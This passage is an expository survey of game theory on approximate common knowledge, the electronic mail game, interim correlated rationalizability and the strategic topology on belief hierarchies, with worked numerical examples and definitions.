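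The word "everyone" is important in the definition. In *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, Morris (1999) shows that a condition he calls iterated p-belief is weaker. It requires that player 1 p-believes E (gives it probability at least p), p-believes that player 2 p-believes E, p-believes that player 2 p-believes that player 1 p-believes E, and so on, with the same conditions for player 2. In his example, the six states 1 to 6 are equally likely. Player 1 can tell apart the groups {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6}, and player 2 can tell apart {1, 3, 4} and {2, 5, 6}. The event {1, 2, 3} is iterated 0.6-belief in state 3, but it is not common 0.6-belief in any state. In state 3, player 2 gives probability 2/3 to {1, 3} and 2/3 to {3, 4}, but only 1/3 to both occurring together. This joint belief is below the 0.6 threshold, and it is the joint belief that an equilibrium depends on.

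Monderer and Samet proved that any equilibrium of a finite game with commonly known payoffs approximately survives when the payoffs are only common p-belief, provided p is close enough to 1. The game then has an approximate equilibrium in which the players still follow the original equilibrium wherever common p-belief holds. Morris and Shin note that there is an exact equilibrium of this kind if the original equilibrium is strict, meaning that any player who deviates alone does worse.

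Oyama (2015), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, sketches a proof for players who know their own payoffs. The proof requires everyone to play the old equilibrium wherever the payoffs are common p-belief, and lets all other types choose best replies. A type required to play the old equilibrium assigns probability at least p to the others playing it too, because the event that the payoffs are common p-belief is p-evident. If the old equilibrium is strict and p is high enough, her required action is a best reply, so the requirement is unnecessary. If it is not strict, she can gain from deviating only when the others depart from it, so her expected gain is at most 1 − p times the largest difference between two payoffs.

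In the investment game, the players have an equilibrium in which they invest if both know that the state is good and this fact is common 2/3-belief. In the electronic mail game, the good state is never common 2/3-belief at a finite k. For any p above (1 − α)/(2 − α), which is below 1/2, all types except t₁₁ and t₂₁ assign the good state probability at least p. But type t₁₂ assigns probability only (1 − α)/(2 − α) to player 2 being a type later than t₂₁, so she fails the second condition for common p-belief. As a result, t₂₂ fails the third, t₁₃ fails the fourth, and every type in the list eventually fails one. If α is 0.01, the good state is common p-belief at t₁₂ and all later types for p up to about 0.497, and at no finite k for any higher p.

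These steps mirror the elimination of Invest, and Oyama shows that the two procedures are equivalent in a class of games with two actions. In these games, a player who chooses the risky action gets 1 − p if the other player also chooses it and −p otherwise. The safe action gives zero and is dominant for any type outside a given event. The risky action survives elimination for exactly those types at which this event is common p-belief. Dividing the payoffs of the investment game by three gives 1/3 or −2/3 for investing, so the electronic mail game belongs to this class with p = 2/3.

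Players can come much closer to common knowledge with fewer messages. Morris and Shin consider a system in which the first general sends one message and the second never replies. In the investment game, if the two states are equally likely and α is 0.01, player 1 gives probability 0.99 to player 2 having received her message after she sends it. If he invests whenever he receives it, her expected payoff from investing is 0.99 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.97. Player 2 knows that she invests whenever he receives a message, so he is willing to invest too. When the message arrives, the good state is common 0.99-belief, even though player 1 does not know that player 2 knows it. In the electronic mail game, by contrast, the players may have a hundred orders of knowledge and still be unable to invest.

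### How special is the example?

Morris and Shin call the longer system foolish because a single message works so well, but they point out that players often cannot choose how they get their information. They report that Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found in 1993 that two players who exchange no messages face the same problem if each observes the payoffs with a little noise. The problem can also arise when no message is lost. In Morris and Shin's example, the generals have no synchronised clocks, and one message always arrives, either at once or after a short delay, each with probability 1/2. Each general earns or loses money at every moment he attacks, depending on whether the other has joined in. Each wants to wait until he is confident that the other has started, and in equilibrium neither ever attacks.

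Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, found that the result also holds with a more realistic timing of messages and can extend to more than two players. It may hold even if the players choose whether to communicate.

The payoffs matter more than these details. Suppose a failed investment costs 0.5 instead of 2, so investing requires a probability of success of only 1/3. Morris and Shin report that if the players have a common prior and an event has probability 1 − q, then for any p below 1/2 the event is common p-belief with probability at least 1 − q(1 − p)/(1 − 2p). So if player 1 knows the state and it is good with probability 0.99, the good state is common 1/3-belief with probability at least 0.98, whatever system of messages the players use. They then have an equilibrium in which they invest at least that often. The electronic mail game shows that no such bound holds for the threshold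 of 2/3.

A more serious objection is that people do not reason through dozens of rounds of elimination. To rule out investing when k is 50, player 1 needs 98 rounds, each requiring a further assumption about what the players expect of each other. If everyone stopped after ten rounds, types far along the list could reasonably invest. In an experiment on a different game, Sefton and Yavaş found results consistent with people following such arguments for only a limited number of steps. Rubinstein himself called the example paradoxical. He found it hard to imagine that a player who saw a high number on the screen would still choose the safe action, and he suggested that the formal analysis uses mathematical induction, which human reasoning does not.

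The objection is a good reason to doubt that real players would behave like t₁ₖ. It is a weaker defence of the product topology, because a modeller who predicts behaviour by eliminating actions that are not best replies needs a finite model that gives nearly the same predictions under that method.

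## Interim correlated rationalizability: a prediction that depends only on beliefs, 2003–2007

Comparing types by their behavior requires a rule that lists the actions a type might choose in any given game. On T*, that list must depend only on the type's belief hierarchy. Bayesian equilibrium does not meet this requirement, as in the investment game with the irrelevant coin toss. Listing every action that a type takes in at least one equilibrium solves the problem in that game, because another equilibrium reverses the roles of heads and tails, but Ely and Pęski give an example in which even this list depends on more than the hierarchy.

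### Two coins that reveal the state together

Two players each choose A, B or a safe action C. If θ = 1, they want to pick the same letter out of A and B, and if θ = 0, they want to pick different ones. The table gives a player's own payoff.

| | θ = 1, same letter | θ = 1, different letters | θ = 0, same letter | θ = 0, different letters | Other player chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | −10 | −10 | 1 | −10 |
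| C | – | – | – | – | 0 |

A player who chooses C gets 0 whatever the other player does.

In the first type space, each player has a single type, and the two values of θ are equally likely. In the second, each player privately sees the result of her own fair coin toss, and θ is 1 if the coins match and 0 if they differ. A player learns nothing about θ from her own coin, because the other coin is equally likely to match it or not. Every type in both spaces therefore assigns probability 1/2 to θ = 1, is certain that the other player does the same, and so on. All these types have the same belief hierarchy, so the heads and tails types are redundant.

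The second type space has an equilibrium in which players choose A after heads and B after tails. If the coins match, the players choose the same action and θ is 1. If the coins differ, they choose different actions and θ is 0. Each player therefore earns 1 for certain. In the first type space, a player who chooses A or B is right only half the time when the other player also chooses A or B, so her expected payoff is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5. If he chooses C, she gets −10. In the only equilibrium, both players choose C.

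Unlike an irrelevant coin, these coins let the players coordinate with θ as well as with each other. A belief hierarchy does not record that the two coins jointly reveal the state. The two type spaces still give different predictions even if we replace equilibrium with the repeated elimination of actions that are never best replies, as long as each player must treat the other's action as independent of θ given the other's type. Only C then survives in the first type space, while all three actions survive in the second.

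### The definition

Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2007), in *Interim correlated rationalizability*, dropped the restriction. Their solution concept grew out of their work on distances between types and became a separate project in 2003. It extends rationalizability, which Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce introduced in 1984 for games with known payoffs. "Interim" means that each player reasons after learning her type. "Correlated" means that she may expect the other player's action to vary with the state even when his type stays the same.

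Take a finite game and a tolerance ε ≥ 0. In round 0 every type keeps every action, so R₀(tᵢ, ε) = Aᵢ. An action aᵢ belongs to Rₖ₊₁(tᵢ, ε) if there is a conjecture ν, which is a probability distribution over Tⱼ × Θ × Aⱼ, that meets three conditions:

1. ν gives probability 1 to combinations (tⱼ, θ, aⱼ) in which aⱼ belongs to Rₖ(tⱼ, ε).
2. For every tⱼ and θ, the sum of ν(tⱼ, θ, aⱼ) over all actions aⱼ equals πᵢ[tᵢ](tⱼ, θ).
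3. For every other action a′ in Aᵢ, Σ ν(tⱼ, θ, aⱼ) · [gᵢ(aᵢ, aⱼ, θ) − gᵢ(a′, aⱼ, θ)] ≥ −ε.

The first condition limits the other player to actions that have survived so far. The second makes the conjecture agree with what the type believes about the state and the other player's type, and the third allows a loss of at most ε against the best reply. The ε-rationalizable actions are those that survive every round:

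R(tᵢ, ε) = R₁(tᵢ, ε) ∩ R₂(tᵢ, ε) ∩ R₃(tᵢ, ε) ∩ …

With ε = 0 these are the interim correlated rationalizable (ICR) actions. In an infinite type space, sums over types become integrals.

In the coin example, player 1 may now conjecture, with probability 1/2 each, that "θ = 1 and player 2 picks A" or "θ = 0 and player 2 picks B". Picking A then earns her 1 for certain. A, B and C all survive in both type spaces, and Ely and Pęski note that no type in any type space has C as its only ICR action.

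The tolerance ε measures how far an action is from being rationalizable. In the investment game with two private signals that are right 80 per cent of the time, a high type gives probability 0.64 to the state being good and the other player being high too. If only high types invest, investing earns her 3 × 0.64 − 2 = −0.08, so Invest is ε-rationalizable for her exactly when ε is at least 0.08. A low type gives the good state probability 0.2 and would expect −1.4 even if the other player always invested in that state, so she needs an ε of 1.4. A high type can expect other high types to invest at ε = 0.08 only because the tolerance applies to both players, so they accept the same loss. Dekel and colleagues proved that for every type, action and finite game, there is a smallest ε at which the action is ε-rationalizable.

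### Why only the hierarchy matters

Dekel and colleagues showed that two types with the same belief hierarchy have the same ICR actions in every game, whichever type spaces they come from. They proved this one round at a time. In the first round, the other player may take any action, and his action may depend on θ in any way, so a type's surviving actions depend only on her belief about θ. In the second round, he can use only the actions that survived the first. Those depend on his first-order belief, so her surviving actions depend only on her second-order belief. Likewise, the actions that survive round k depend only on beliefs up to order k.

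The correlation with θ is essential when one merges redundant types. Suppose player 1 sees heads and expects player 2 to pick A after heads and B after tails. From her point of view, he has heads exactly when θ = 1. If one merges his two types into one, her conjecture becomes that this single type picks A when θ = 1 and B when θ = 0. ICR permits this conjecture, so merging the types removes none of her options. A rule that required his action to be independent of θ would forbid the conjecture and shrink her options, even though her beliefs about θ and about his beliefs had not changed.

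The result also holds for infinite type spaces, without any topological assumptions about them. Dekel and colleagues showed that even with infinitely many types, the actions that survive all the finite rounds are best replies to one another, so elimination does not have to continue. Their printed proof had a gap, which they filled in a later note, *Completion of the Proof of Proposition 4 in "Interim Correlated Rationalizability"*.

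### ICR as equilibrium in an unknown type space

An action is ICR for a type if and only if some type with the same hierarchy, in some type space, plays it in an equilibrium. The "if" direction holds because equilibrium actions are best replies to each other, so elimination never removes them, and types with the same hierarchy have the same ICR actions.

For the other direction, we start from a finite type space and make a new type (t, a) for every type t and every ICR action a of t. The belief of (t, a) is the conjecture ν that justifies a, with each pair of the other player's type and action treated as one of that player's new types. It is an equilibrium for every type (t, a) to play a, because a is a best reply to ν. The second condition on ν ensures that (t, a) has the same belief hierarchy as t. ICR therefore suits an analyst who knows the players' beliefs about payoffs but not what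 other signals they may have seen.

The enlarged type space need not have a common prior, even if the original one does, and this can lead to odd predictions. Dekel and colleagues describe a betting game in which θ is a fair coin toss that neither player sees. If both players bet, player 2 pays player 1 three units when θ = 1, and player 1 pays player 2 three units when θ = 0. Each player who bets also pays a fee of 1, whether or not the other bets. Player 1 can conjecture that player 2 will bet exactly when θ = 1, in which case betting earns her 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Player 2 can conjecture that player 1 will bet exactly when θ = 0, so betting is ICR for both. But the players lose money in total whenever anyone bets. Under a common prior, their expected payoffs would then sum to less than zero, so at least one of them would do better by not betting, which guarantees zero. Betting therefore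 never occurs in an equilibrium of a type space with a common prior.

Dekel and colleagues accept this consequence. In their view, a conjecture describes one player's uncertainty and does not imply that anyone has arranged for the actions to vary with the state. Robert Aumann had defended correlated conjectures about two opponents in the same way, arguing that what a third player thinks the first will do may depend on what he thinks the second will do, even if those two act independently. ICR treats chance as one more opponent. If player 1 does not know what determines player 2's choice, she has no particular reason to think that choice is independent of θ.

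They also criticise a compromise that allows correlation among opponents' actions but not between those actions and the state. Under that rule, nobody bets in the two-player game. Betting becomes rationalizable again if the game includes a bystander who knows θ, has a constant payoff and doesn't affect anyone else's. Player 1 may then believe that player 2's action varies with the bystander's, and that the bystander's varies with θ. The prediction would therefore depend on whether the modeller includes the bystander.

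Dekel and colleagues also chose ICR over equilibrium because many hierarchies in T* fit no common prior. Without one, they argue, neither the players' reasoning about each other nor learning justifies equilibrium. ICR requires only that everyone is rational, everyone is certain of this, and so on, with the same certainty about the type space, and it gives exactly the actions consistent with these assumptions.

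### Ely and Pęski's alternative

Ely and Pęski kept the independent conjectures and changed how beliefs are described. They ask what a player would believe about θ if she learned the other player's type. Her new first-order belief is the probability distribution she holds over these conditional beliefs before learning that type. Her second-order belief is a joint distribution over her own conditional belief and the other player's new first-order belief, and higher orders follow in the usual way. They call the resulting sequence a Δ-hierarchy.

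Δ-hierarchies distinguish the two versions of the coin example. In the version with private coins, learning the other player's coin would reveal θ, so each player thinks she would be equally likely to become certain of θ = 1 or of θ = 0. In the version with one type each, each player already knows the other's type, so she is certain that her conditional belief gives each value of θ probability 1/2. The heads and tails types still share a Δ-hierarchy, as they should, because they have the same options in every game.

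For two players, Ely and Pęski proved that types with the same Δ-hierarchy have the same independently rationalizable actions in every game. They also proved that for any two types with different Δ-hierarchies, there is a finite game in which these actions differ.

This approach gives sharper predictions than ICR when the modeller knows everything the players have observed. In the betting game with one type each, betting loses 1 on average against any independent conjecture, so nobody bets. But the modeller has to specify every payoff-irrelevant signal correctly, because a pair of private coins like those in the example can change the prediction. The space of hierarchies is also larger, because it is built from the set of all beliefs about Θ rather than from the finite set Θ itself. Even when θ has only two values, that set of beliefs is a line segment. ICR makes weaker predictions but works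 with the ordinary space T*, so it is more convenient for studying whether finite types can approximate T*.

Dekel and colleagues report that ICR and its independent version make the same predictions in games with strategic complementarities, where a higher action by one player makes a higher action more attractive to the other. The investment game is one example. The two versions also agree in two-player games in which each player knows her own payoffs, and whenever ICR leaves only one action.

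### How any rationalizable action can become the only one

The elimination in the electronic mail game started from a payoff state in which not investing was dominant, meaning that it was better whatever the other player did. In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) showed that the argument also works in the opposite direction. To see how, we can add a third state to the investment game, θ = 2, in which Invest gives a payoff of 1 whatever the other player does. We then take the message system of the electronic mail game, leave out the separate case of common knowledge, and replace the bad state with the new one.

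If each message gets lost with probability α = 0.6, every type after the first gives probability 1/(2 − 0.6), or about 0.71, to the other player having the previous type in the list. Type t₁₁ knows that θ = 2 and invests. Type t₂₁ gives probability 0.71 to the other player being t₁₁, so even if no other type invests, he expects at least 0.71 − 2 × 0.29, or about 0.14, from investing. Type t₁₂ knows that θ = 1 and gives probability 0.71 to the other player being t₂₁, so she expects at least 0.14 too. The same argument applies to each later type, so every type invests. As k grows, t₁ₖ still converges in the product topology to common knowledge that θ = 1, where both actions are rationalizable. These types, which can only invest, therefore have the same limit as the types in Rubinstein's sequence, which can only stay out.

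Weinstein and Yildiz's structure theorem extends this to all finite games that satisfy a richness condition, which requires every action of every player to be strictly dominant in some payoff state. For any finite type and any action that is ICR for that type, there are finite types arbitrarily close to it in the product topology for which that action is the only ICR action. These nearby types can even come from type spaces with a common prior.

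The proof turns conjectures about actions into beliefs about types. Suppose action a is ICR for type t. If a is only tied for best, give t a tiny extra probability of the state in which a is dominant. This breaks the tie, so one can assume that a is the only best reply to some conjecture. The construction then proceeds in steps:

- For each action b of the other player, introduce a type who is certain of a state in which b is dominant. This type can only play b.
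- Let p(θ, b) be the probability that t's conjecture gives to the state being θ and the other player choosing b. Build a new type who gives the same probability to the state being θ and the other player being the type who can only play b. She has no choice about what to conjecture, and her only best reply is a. For each θ, her probabilities add up to the same total as before, so her first-order belief is exactly that of t.
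- Carry out the same construction for the other player's types and then use these new types in place of the ones who are certain of a dominant action. The next type built for player 1 agrees with t at the first two orders. Each repetition adds one more order.

After k repetitions, the new type has the same beliefs as t up to order k, and a is her only action left after k + 1 rounds of elimination. The chain starts with types whose beliefs are very different, but they enter the new type's beliefs only at orders above k. The conjecture p may correlate the other player's action with θ, in which case the new type believes that the other player's type is correlated with θ in the same way. The theorem therefore covers every ICR action, including those that independent conjectures would rule out.

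It also follows that types with a single ICR action form an open and dense set in T* under the product topology. The set is dense because finite types are dense and every finite type has types with a single ICR action arbitrarily close to it. It is open because an action that is ICR for every type in a convergent sequence is also ICR for the limit, so small enough changes in beliefs cannot add an ICR action. A finite type with several ICR actions lies on the border between regions, in each of which a different one of these actions is the only ICR action.

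### Does the theorem undermine equilibrium selection?

When a game has several equilibria, economists often use a further criterion to choose among them. If the state in the investment game is known to be good, Pareto dominance selects the equilibrium in which both players invest, because both are better off. Risk dominance selects the one in which both stay out, because the threshold for investing, 2/3, is above one half. Carlsson and van Damme used their 1993 result on noisy observations to argue for risk dominance. Weinstein and Yildiz reply that this result depends on the kind of noise. Building on a 2000 example by Morris and Shin, they show that if the players also see a public signal, either equilibrium can become the unique outcome as the noise disappears.

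Weinstein and Yildiz consider a researcher who can observe the players' beliefs only up to some finite order, and with slight error. Whatever criterion she uses to select among ICR actions, she cannot rule out a nearby type for whom a different ICR action is the only possible one. Under richness, the criterion therefore adds no robust predictions beyond those that hold for all ICR actions. Their later paper, *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, extends the argument to repeated games. It shows that any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what she can secure alone are the only rationalizable payoffs for some slightly changed types.

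One objection is that investing spreads in the example above only if α is more than 1/2, so the prior has to give the unusual state θ = 2 a probability of more than 1/2. In Rubinstein's version, by contrast, a bad state with probability 0.01 is enough to stop all investment. In a 1997 article on robustness, Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris allowed only models in which different payoffs have a small prior probability. By that standard, nearby models can force the players to stay out but cannot force them to invest, so risk dominance keeps its special status.

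Weinstein and Yildiz answer that the prior is often a fiction analysts introduce to describe beliefs the players already have, and that a researcher could work it out only from the entire hierarchy. They concede that the situation is different if the players really did start from a known prior. Suppose the researcher thinks that the players may have common knowledge of the state, or may be in one of two electronic mail games in which half of all messages get lost. Long exchanges are very unlikely in those games, so if she observes that the players have many orders of knowledge, she should be almost certain that they have common knowledge, and she can apply her criterion to that case.

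The richness condition is also open to doubt. With only the two original states, staying out is ICR for every type in the investment game because nobody wants to invest alone, so no change in beliefs can make investing the only ICR action. Penta (2013) points out that richness means dropping all common knowledge about payoffs, which is often a more demanding test than a modeller needs. Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, adds that the original condition fails almost automatically in games with several moves, because a strategy cannot be strictly dominant if it differs from another only at a point that play never reaches. Wang characterises the robust refinements that remain when a modeller relaxes only some assumptions about payoffs. For example, if she doubts only whether the first mover's information in a signalling game is private, a sharper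 prediction can survive.

The theorem also assumes that all players can reason through any number of rounds, which Rubinstein doubted. Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, relaxed this assumption and showed that every strict equilibrium is robust in a class of the resulting models, so a researcher can still choose among them.

The structure theorem is therefore a strong argument against choosing an equilibrium using only finitely many orders of beliefs, but a much weaker one when the modeller has good evidence about the prior or about which payoffs are possible. The argument also depends on the product topology. Dekel and colleagues point out that if types count as close only when they behave similarly in every game, then for some types with several ICR actions, all sufficiently close types also have several.

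## The Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris distance between types, 2006

In the electronic mail game, types that are close in the product topology behave differently. A stricter topology can prevent this, but it may be too strict to be useful. In the discrete topology, behaviour is trivially continuous, but no type approximates any other. Dekel and colleagues looked for a topology between these two that was no stricter than necessary for a player's behaviour to vary continuously with her type, so that simple types could still approximate complicated ones. Chen and Xiong (2008), in *“Topologies on types”: Correction*, describe the result, the strategic topology, as "just strong enough" for continuity.

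### Why the smallest loss is the quantity to track

Even in games of complete information, an arbitrarily small change in payoffs can change which actions are rationalizable. Suppose both players know that the state is good, but joint investment gives each of them a payoff of λ instead of 1. Investing alone still gives −2. If λ is zero or more, Invest is a best reply to Invest and therefore rationalizable. If λ is −1/n, only Not is rationalizable, however large n is. As n grows, these games converge to the game with λ = 0, where Invest is rationalizable.

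This jump is harmless because at λ = −0.001, a player who invests along with the other gives up only a thousandth of a unit. The set of exact best replies changes abruptly because it includes actions that tie for best but excludes any that fall even slightly short. The smallest ε at which Invest is ε-rationalizable equals −λ when λ is negative and zero otherwise, so it falls continuously to zero as λ rises to zero.

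Dekel and colleagues point out that this holds generally under complete information. If payoffs depend continuously on some parameter, so does the smallest ε that makes an action an ε-best reply or ε-rationalizable. For approximate Nash equilibria, they cite Fudenberg and Levine's *Limit Games and Limit Equilibria* (1986), which studied when the equilibria of a game are limits of approximate equilibria of smaller games. Dekel and colleagues wanted the same kind of continuity when beliefs change instead of payoffs.

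In the example with two private signals, suppose each signal is right with probability q and only high types invest. A high type then expects 3q² − 2 from investing. Investing abruptly becomes rationalizable for her when q reaches about 0.816, but the smallest ε that makes investing ε-rationalizable for her falls gradually, from 0.08 at q = 0.80 to about 0.03 at q = 0.81 and zero at q ≈ 0.816.

In the electronic mail game, the smallest ε itself jumps. Chen, Di Tillio and colleagues (2010), in *Uniform topologies on types*, stress how unusual this is. In games of complete information, an equilibrium in which every player strictly prefers her action survives small changes in payoffs, because such changes can only break ties. The type t₁∞, who has common knowledge of the good state, strictly prefers to invest if she expects the other player to do so. Yet for any finite number of orders, there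 are types whose beliefs match hers at those orders but for whom Invest is not rationalizable.

### The distance in one game

For a type t of player i, an action a and a finite game G, let

hᵢ(t | a, G) = the smallest ε ≥ 0 for which a is ε-rationalizable for t in G.

The distance between two types, for this game and action, is the difference between their smallest losses:

dᵢ(t, t′ | a, G) = |hᵢ(t | a, G) − hᵢ(t′ | a, G)|.

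In the private-signal example, h for Invest is 0 for a high type whose signals are 90 per cent accurate and 0.08 for one whose signals are 80 per cent accurate, so these two types are 0.08 apart. For the corresponding low types, h is 1.7 and 1.4, so they are 0.3 apart. Staying out is always a best reply to a player who stays out, so h for Not is zero for every type in the investment game, and this action alone does not distinguish between types.

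A single game can also fail to separate two types by any action. When signals are 90 per cent accurate, a high type with a private signal and a high type with a shared signal can both rationalize Invest and Not at no loss. Their beliefs about each other still differ, and another game might separate them. A distance that reflects behaviour in general therefore has to cover many games.

### From one game to every game

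Dekel and colleagues sort games by their number of actions. Let Gᵐ be the set of all games in which each player has m actions, labelled 1 to m, and all payoffs lie between −M and M for some fixed bound M. Once the labels are fixed, a game is simply a payoff function g. The full distance is

d(t, t′) = Σₘ βᵐ · sup |hᵢ(t | a, g) − hᵢ(t′ | a, g)|, with 0 < β < 1.

The supremum (sup) is the largest gap over all actions a and all games g in Gᵐ or, if there is no largest gap, the smallest number that no gap exceeds. The sum runs over all positive integers m. The strategic topology is the topology that d generates.

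An action can lose at most 2M, the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs, so every gap is at most 2M and the weights βᵐ make the sum finite. The weights also make d less sensitive to gaps in larger games. If β is 1/2 and two types are 0.001 apart, their smallest losses differ by at most 0.004 in any game with two actions, but in a game with ten actions the gap can be as large as 1.024. If a sequence of types converges to a limit under d, every term in the sum shrinks to zero, so the gaps disappear in games of every size, though perhaps more slowly in larger ones.

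This leniency is deliberate. In applications with many actions, neighbouring actions usually have similar payoffs, as when a firm chooses between a price of 10.00 and one of 10.01. The games in Gᵐ need not have this structure, so Dekel and colleagues thought it too demanding to require equally fast convergence in all of them. They treated that requirement separately, as the uniform strategic topology.

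### Bounded payoffs

Without the bound M on payoffs, the distance would be useless. Multiplying all payoffs in a game by a million also multiplies every h by a million, so a gap of 0.001 becomes a gap of 1,000. Any two types with different hierarchies differ in some game, as the belief-reporting game below shows, and rescaling that game could make the difference arbitrarily large. Dekel and colleagues conclude that without a bound, only the discrete topology would make behaviour continuous. The size of the bound does not matter, because doubling M doubles all the distances and does not change which sequences converge.

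The bound also makes convergence easier to check. If two games' payoffs differ by at most D, then h differs by at most 2D between them, because a loss is a difference between two payoffs. With m actions and bounded payoffs, every game is therefore close to one of finitely many games. So if the gap between tⁿ and t goes to zero in each m-action game, the largest gap over all m-action games does too.

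Some economic theory depends on unbounded payoffs. In 1985, Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed that a seller in an auction can extract the bidders' entire surplus when their private information is correlated. If the correlation is slight, each bidder's beliefs vary only slightly with their private information, so the seller may have to offer side bets with very large stakes. Dekel and colleagues say it is unclear what their results can add to the debate about how common full extraction is, and they call the discrete topology the "right" one for that problem.

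### One set of states for every game

The definition keeps the set Θ and the players' beliefs fixed while the actions and payoffs vary. In the investment game, θ = 1 is the good state, but in another game with the same Θ it may be the bad one, or θ may not affect payoffs. One can think of θ as a physical fact, such as whether a field contains oil, and of each game as a different contract the players might face.

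Dekel and colleagues compare this to Leonard Savage's assumption in decision theory that a person can choose among all conceivable acts, including ones that no one would ever offer her. Separating beliefs from games is standard in mechanism design, where a designer chooses the rules for players whose information is given. But it conflicts with a broader reading of the universal type space, on which a type describes all of a player's uncertainty, including her uncertainty about the payoff functions, so that her beliefs cannot be specified without specifying the game.

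The assumption also restricts the games to those whose payoffs depend only on θ and the actions, not directly on anyone's beliefs. Chen and colleagues note that earlier work on similar topologies, by Monderer and Samet and by Kajii and Morris, had no such restriction. At the other extreme, Gossner and Veiel (2026), in *Strategic Type Spaces*, focus on one particular game and ignore every difference between types that does not matter in it.

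### Upper and lower convergence

A finite model can go wrong in two ways. It may allow an action that the original type would reject, or it may exclude an action that the original type could take. Dekel and colleagues have a separate condition for each error. Let tⁿ be a sequence of types and t its proposed limit. For each m there must be numbers εₙ that shrink to zero and satisfy, for every n, every action a and every game g in Gᵐ:

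- upper strategic convergence: hᵢ(t | a, g) < hᵢ(tⁿ | a, g) + εₙ
- lower strategic convergence: hᵢ(tⁿ | a, g) < hᵢ(t | a, g) + εₙ.

Under upper convergence, an action that is nearly rationalizable for the approximating types is nearly rationalizable for t. If the loss it requires for tⁿ shrinks to zero, it is fully rationalizable for t. Under lower convergence, an action that is rationalizable for t requires only a vanishing loss for tⁿ. (The published article also states the two conditions with limits superior and inferior, but there the inequalities are the wrong way round. The proofs use the versions above.)

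The distance d(tⁿ, t) goes to zero exactly when both conditions hold. *Characterizing the Strategic Impact of Misspecified Beliefs* (Chen, Di Tillio and colleagues, 2017) combines them into one requirement that is easier to remember. In every finite game, an action must be rationalizable for t if and only if, for every ε > 0, it is ε-rationalizable for tⁿ once n is large enough.

The two conditions turn out to be very unequal. Dekel and colleagues proved that

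lower convergence ⇔ convergence in d ⇒ product convergence ⇔ upper convergence.

A sequence of types that converges in the product topology can fail to converge in the strategic topology only if some action is rationalizable for the limit type but not approximately rationalizable for types in the sequence. To show that a sequence converges in the strategic topology, it is enough to check lower convergence.

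### Why product convergence prevents spurious actions

The proof that product convergence implies upper convergence follows the players' conjectures to the limit. Suppose that tⁿ converges to t in the product topology and that action a is ε-rationalizable for every tⁿ. Each tⁿ then has a conjecture νⁿ about the state, the other player's type and his action that justifies a with a loss of at most ε. Since T* is compact and there are finitely many states and actions, some subsequence of these conjectures converges weakly to a conjecture ν. It remains to check that ν meets the three conditions in the definition of ICR for type t:

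- The other player takes only ε-rationalizable actions. The combinations of type, state and action that satisfy this form a closed set, and a weak limit of distributions that give a closed set probability 1 also gives it probability 1.
- The conjecture agrees with t's belief about the state and the other player's type. This holds because the correspondence between hierarchies and beliefs in T* is continuous, so the beliefs of tⁿ converge to the belief of t.
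- Action a loses at most ε. Expected payoffs converge along with the conjectures, so the loss under ν is at most ε too.

Action a is therefore ε-rationalizable for t as well, and the smallest loss cannot jump up in the limit.

The argument does not work in reverse. In the electronic mail game, t₁∞ can justify investing by conjecturing that the other player has type t₂∞ and invests. Adapting this conjecture to a nearby type t₁ₖ would require moving the probability from t₂∞ to t₂ₖ₋₁ and t₂ₖ, which are close to t₂∞ in the product topology but for which Invest is not rationalizable. An action can be rationalizable for a limit type without being rationalizable for any type in the sequence, and beliefs that put probability on types in the sequence can converge weakly to a belief that puts it on the limit type.

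### A game in which players report their beliefs

The other step is to show that upper convergence and lower convergence each imply product convergence. Dekel and colleagues needed games that detect any difference in beliefs at any finite order, so they had the players report their beliefs and paid them by a proper scoring rule, a payment formula that gives a player the highest expected payoff for reporting exactly what she believes.

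For first-order beliefs, a player who reports the distribution q receives

2q(θ) − Σ q(θ′)²

when the true state is θ, where the sum runs over all states θ′. Without the squared terms, a player who thought the good state more likely would do best to claim certainty. With them, if her true belief is p, reporting q instead costs her the sum of the squared differences between p and q. With two states, a player who gives the good state probability 0.8 loses 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 by reporting 0.9.

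The game must be finite, so players choose their reports from a grid, such as the multiples of 0.1. Each player picks the grid point nearest to her belief. If the grid is fine enough, types whose first-order beliefs differ noticeably choose different reports.

In the second part of the report, each player states a joint distribution over the state and the other player's first-order report. Her payoff from this part follows the same kind of formula, applied to the actual state and his actual report. Since his first-order report is close to his true first-order belief, she does best by stating her own second-order belief, up to rounding. The third part concerns the state and the first two parts of his report, and so on up to any chosen order k. The payoff from each part depends only on the state and the other player's lower parts, so one can work out the rationalizable reports one order at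 a time. If the total payoffs exceed M, multiplying them by a small enough positive number brings them within the bound.

This game separates the two high types that the investment game could not. Both give the good state probability 0.9, but their second-order beliefs differ:

| | Good state, other reports 0.9 | Good state, other reports 0.1 | Bad state, other reports 0.9 | Bad state, other reports 0.1 |
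|---|---|---|---|---|
| High type, private signals | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| High type, shared signal | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

Suppose second-order reports are restricted to multiples of 0.01. The type with a shared signal can report her row at no loss. The type with a private signal would lose 4 × 0.09² = 0.0324 from the same report, provided the other player's first-order report is accurate. At any tolerance below 0.02 it must be accurate, because moving one step along the first-order grid loses that player 0.02. The smallest loss for this report is therefore zero for the type with a shared signal and at least 0.02 for the type with a private signal.

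In general, for every order k and every c > 0, one can choose a number of actions m and an ε > 0 that work for all pairs of types. Whenever the kth-order beliefs of two types are more than c apart, some m-action game has an action whose smallest loss is at least ε higher for one type than for the other. The same holds with the two types swapped. If tⁿ does not converge to t in the product topology, then at some order k, infinitely many of the types tⁿ have beliefs more than some c away from those of t. Each of these types differs from t by at least ε in both directions in some m-action game, so both upper and lower convergence fail.

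It also follows that d is zero only between identical hierarchies, so it is a metric. Gossner and Veiel credit the 2007 article on ICR with the corresponding result that types with different hierarchies have different ICR actions in some game.

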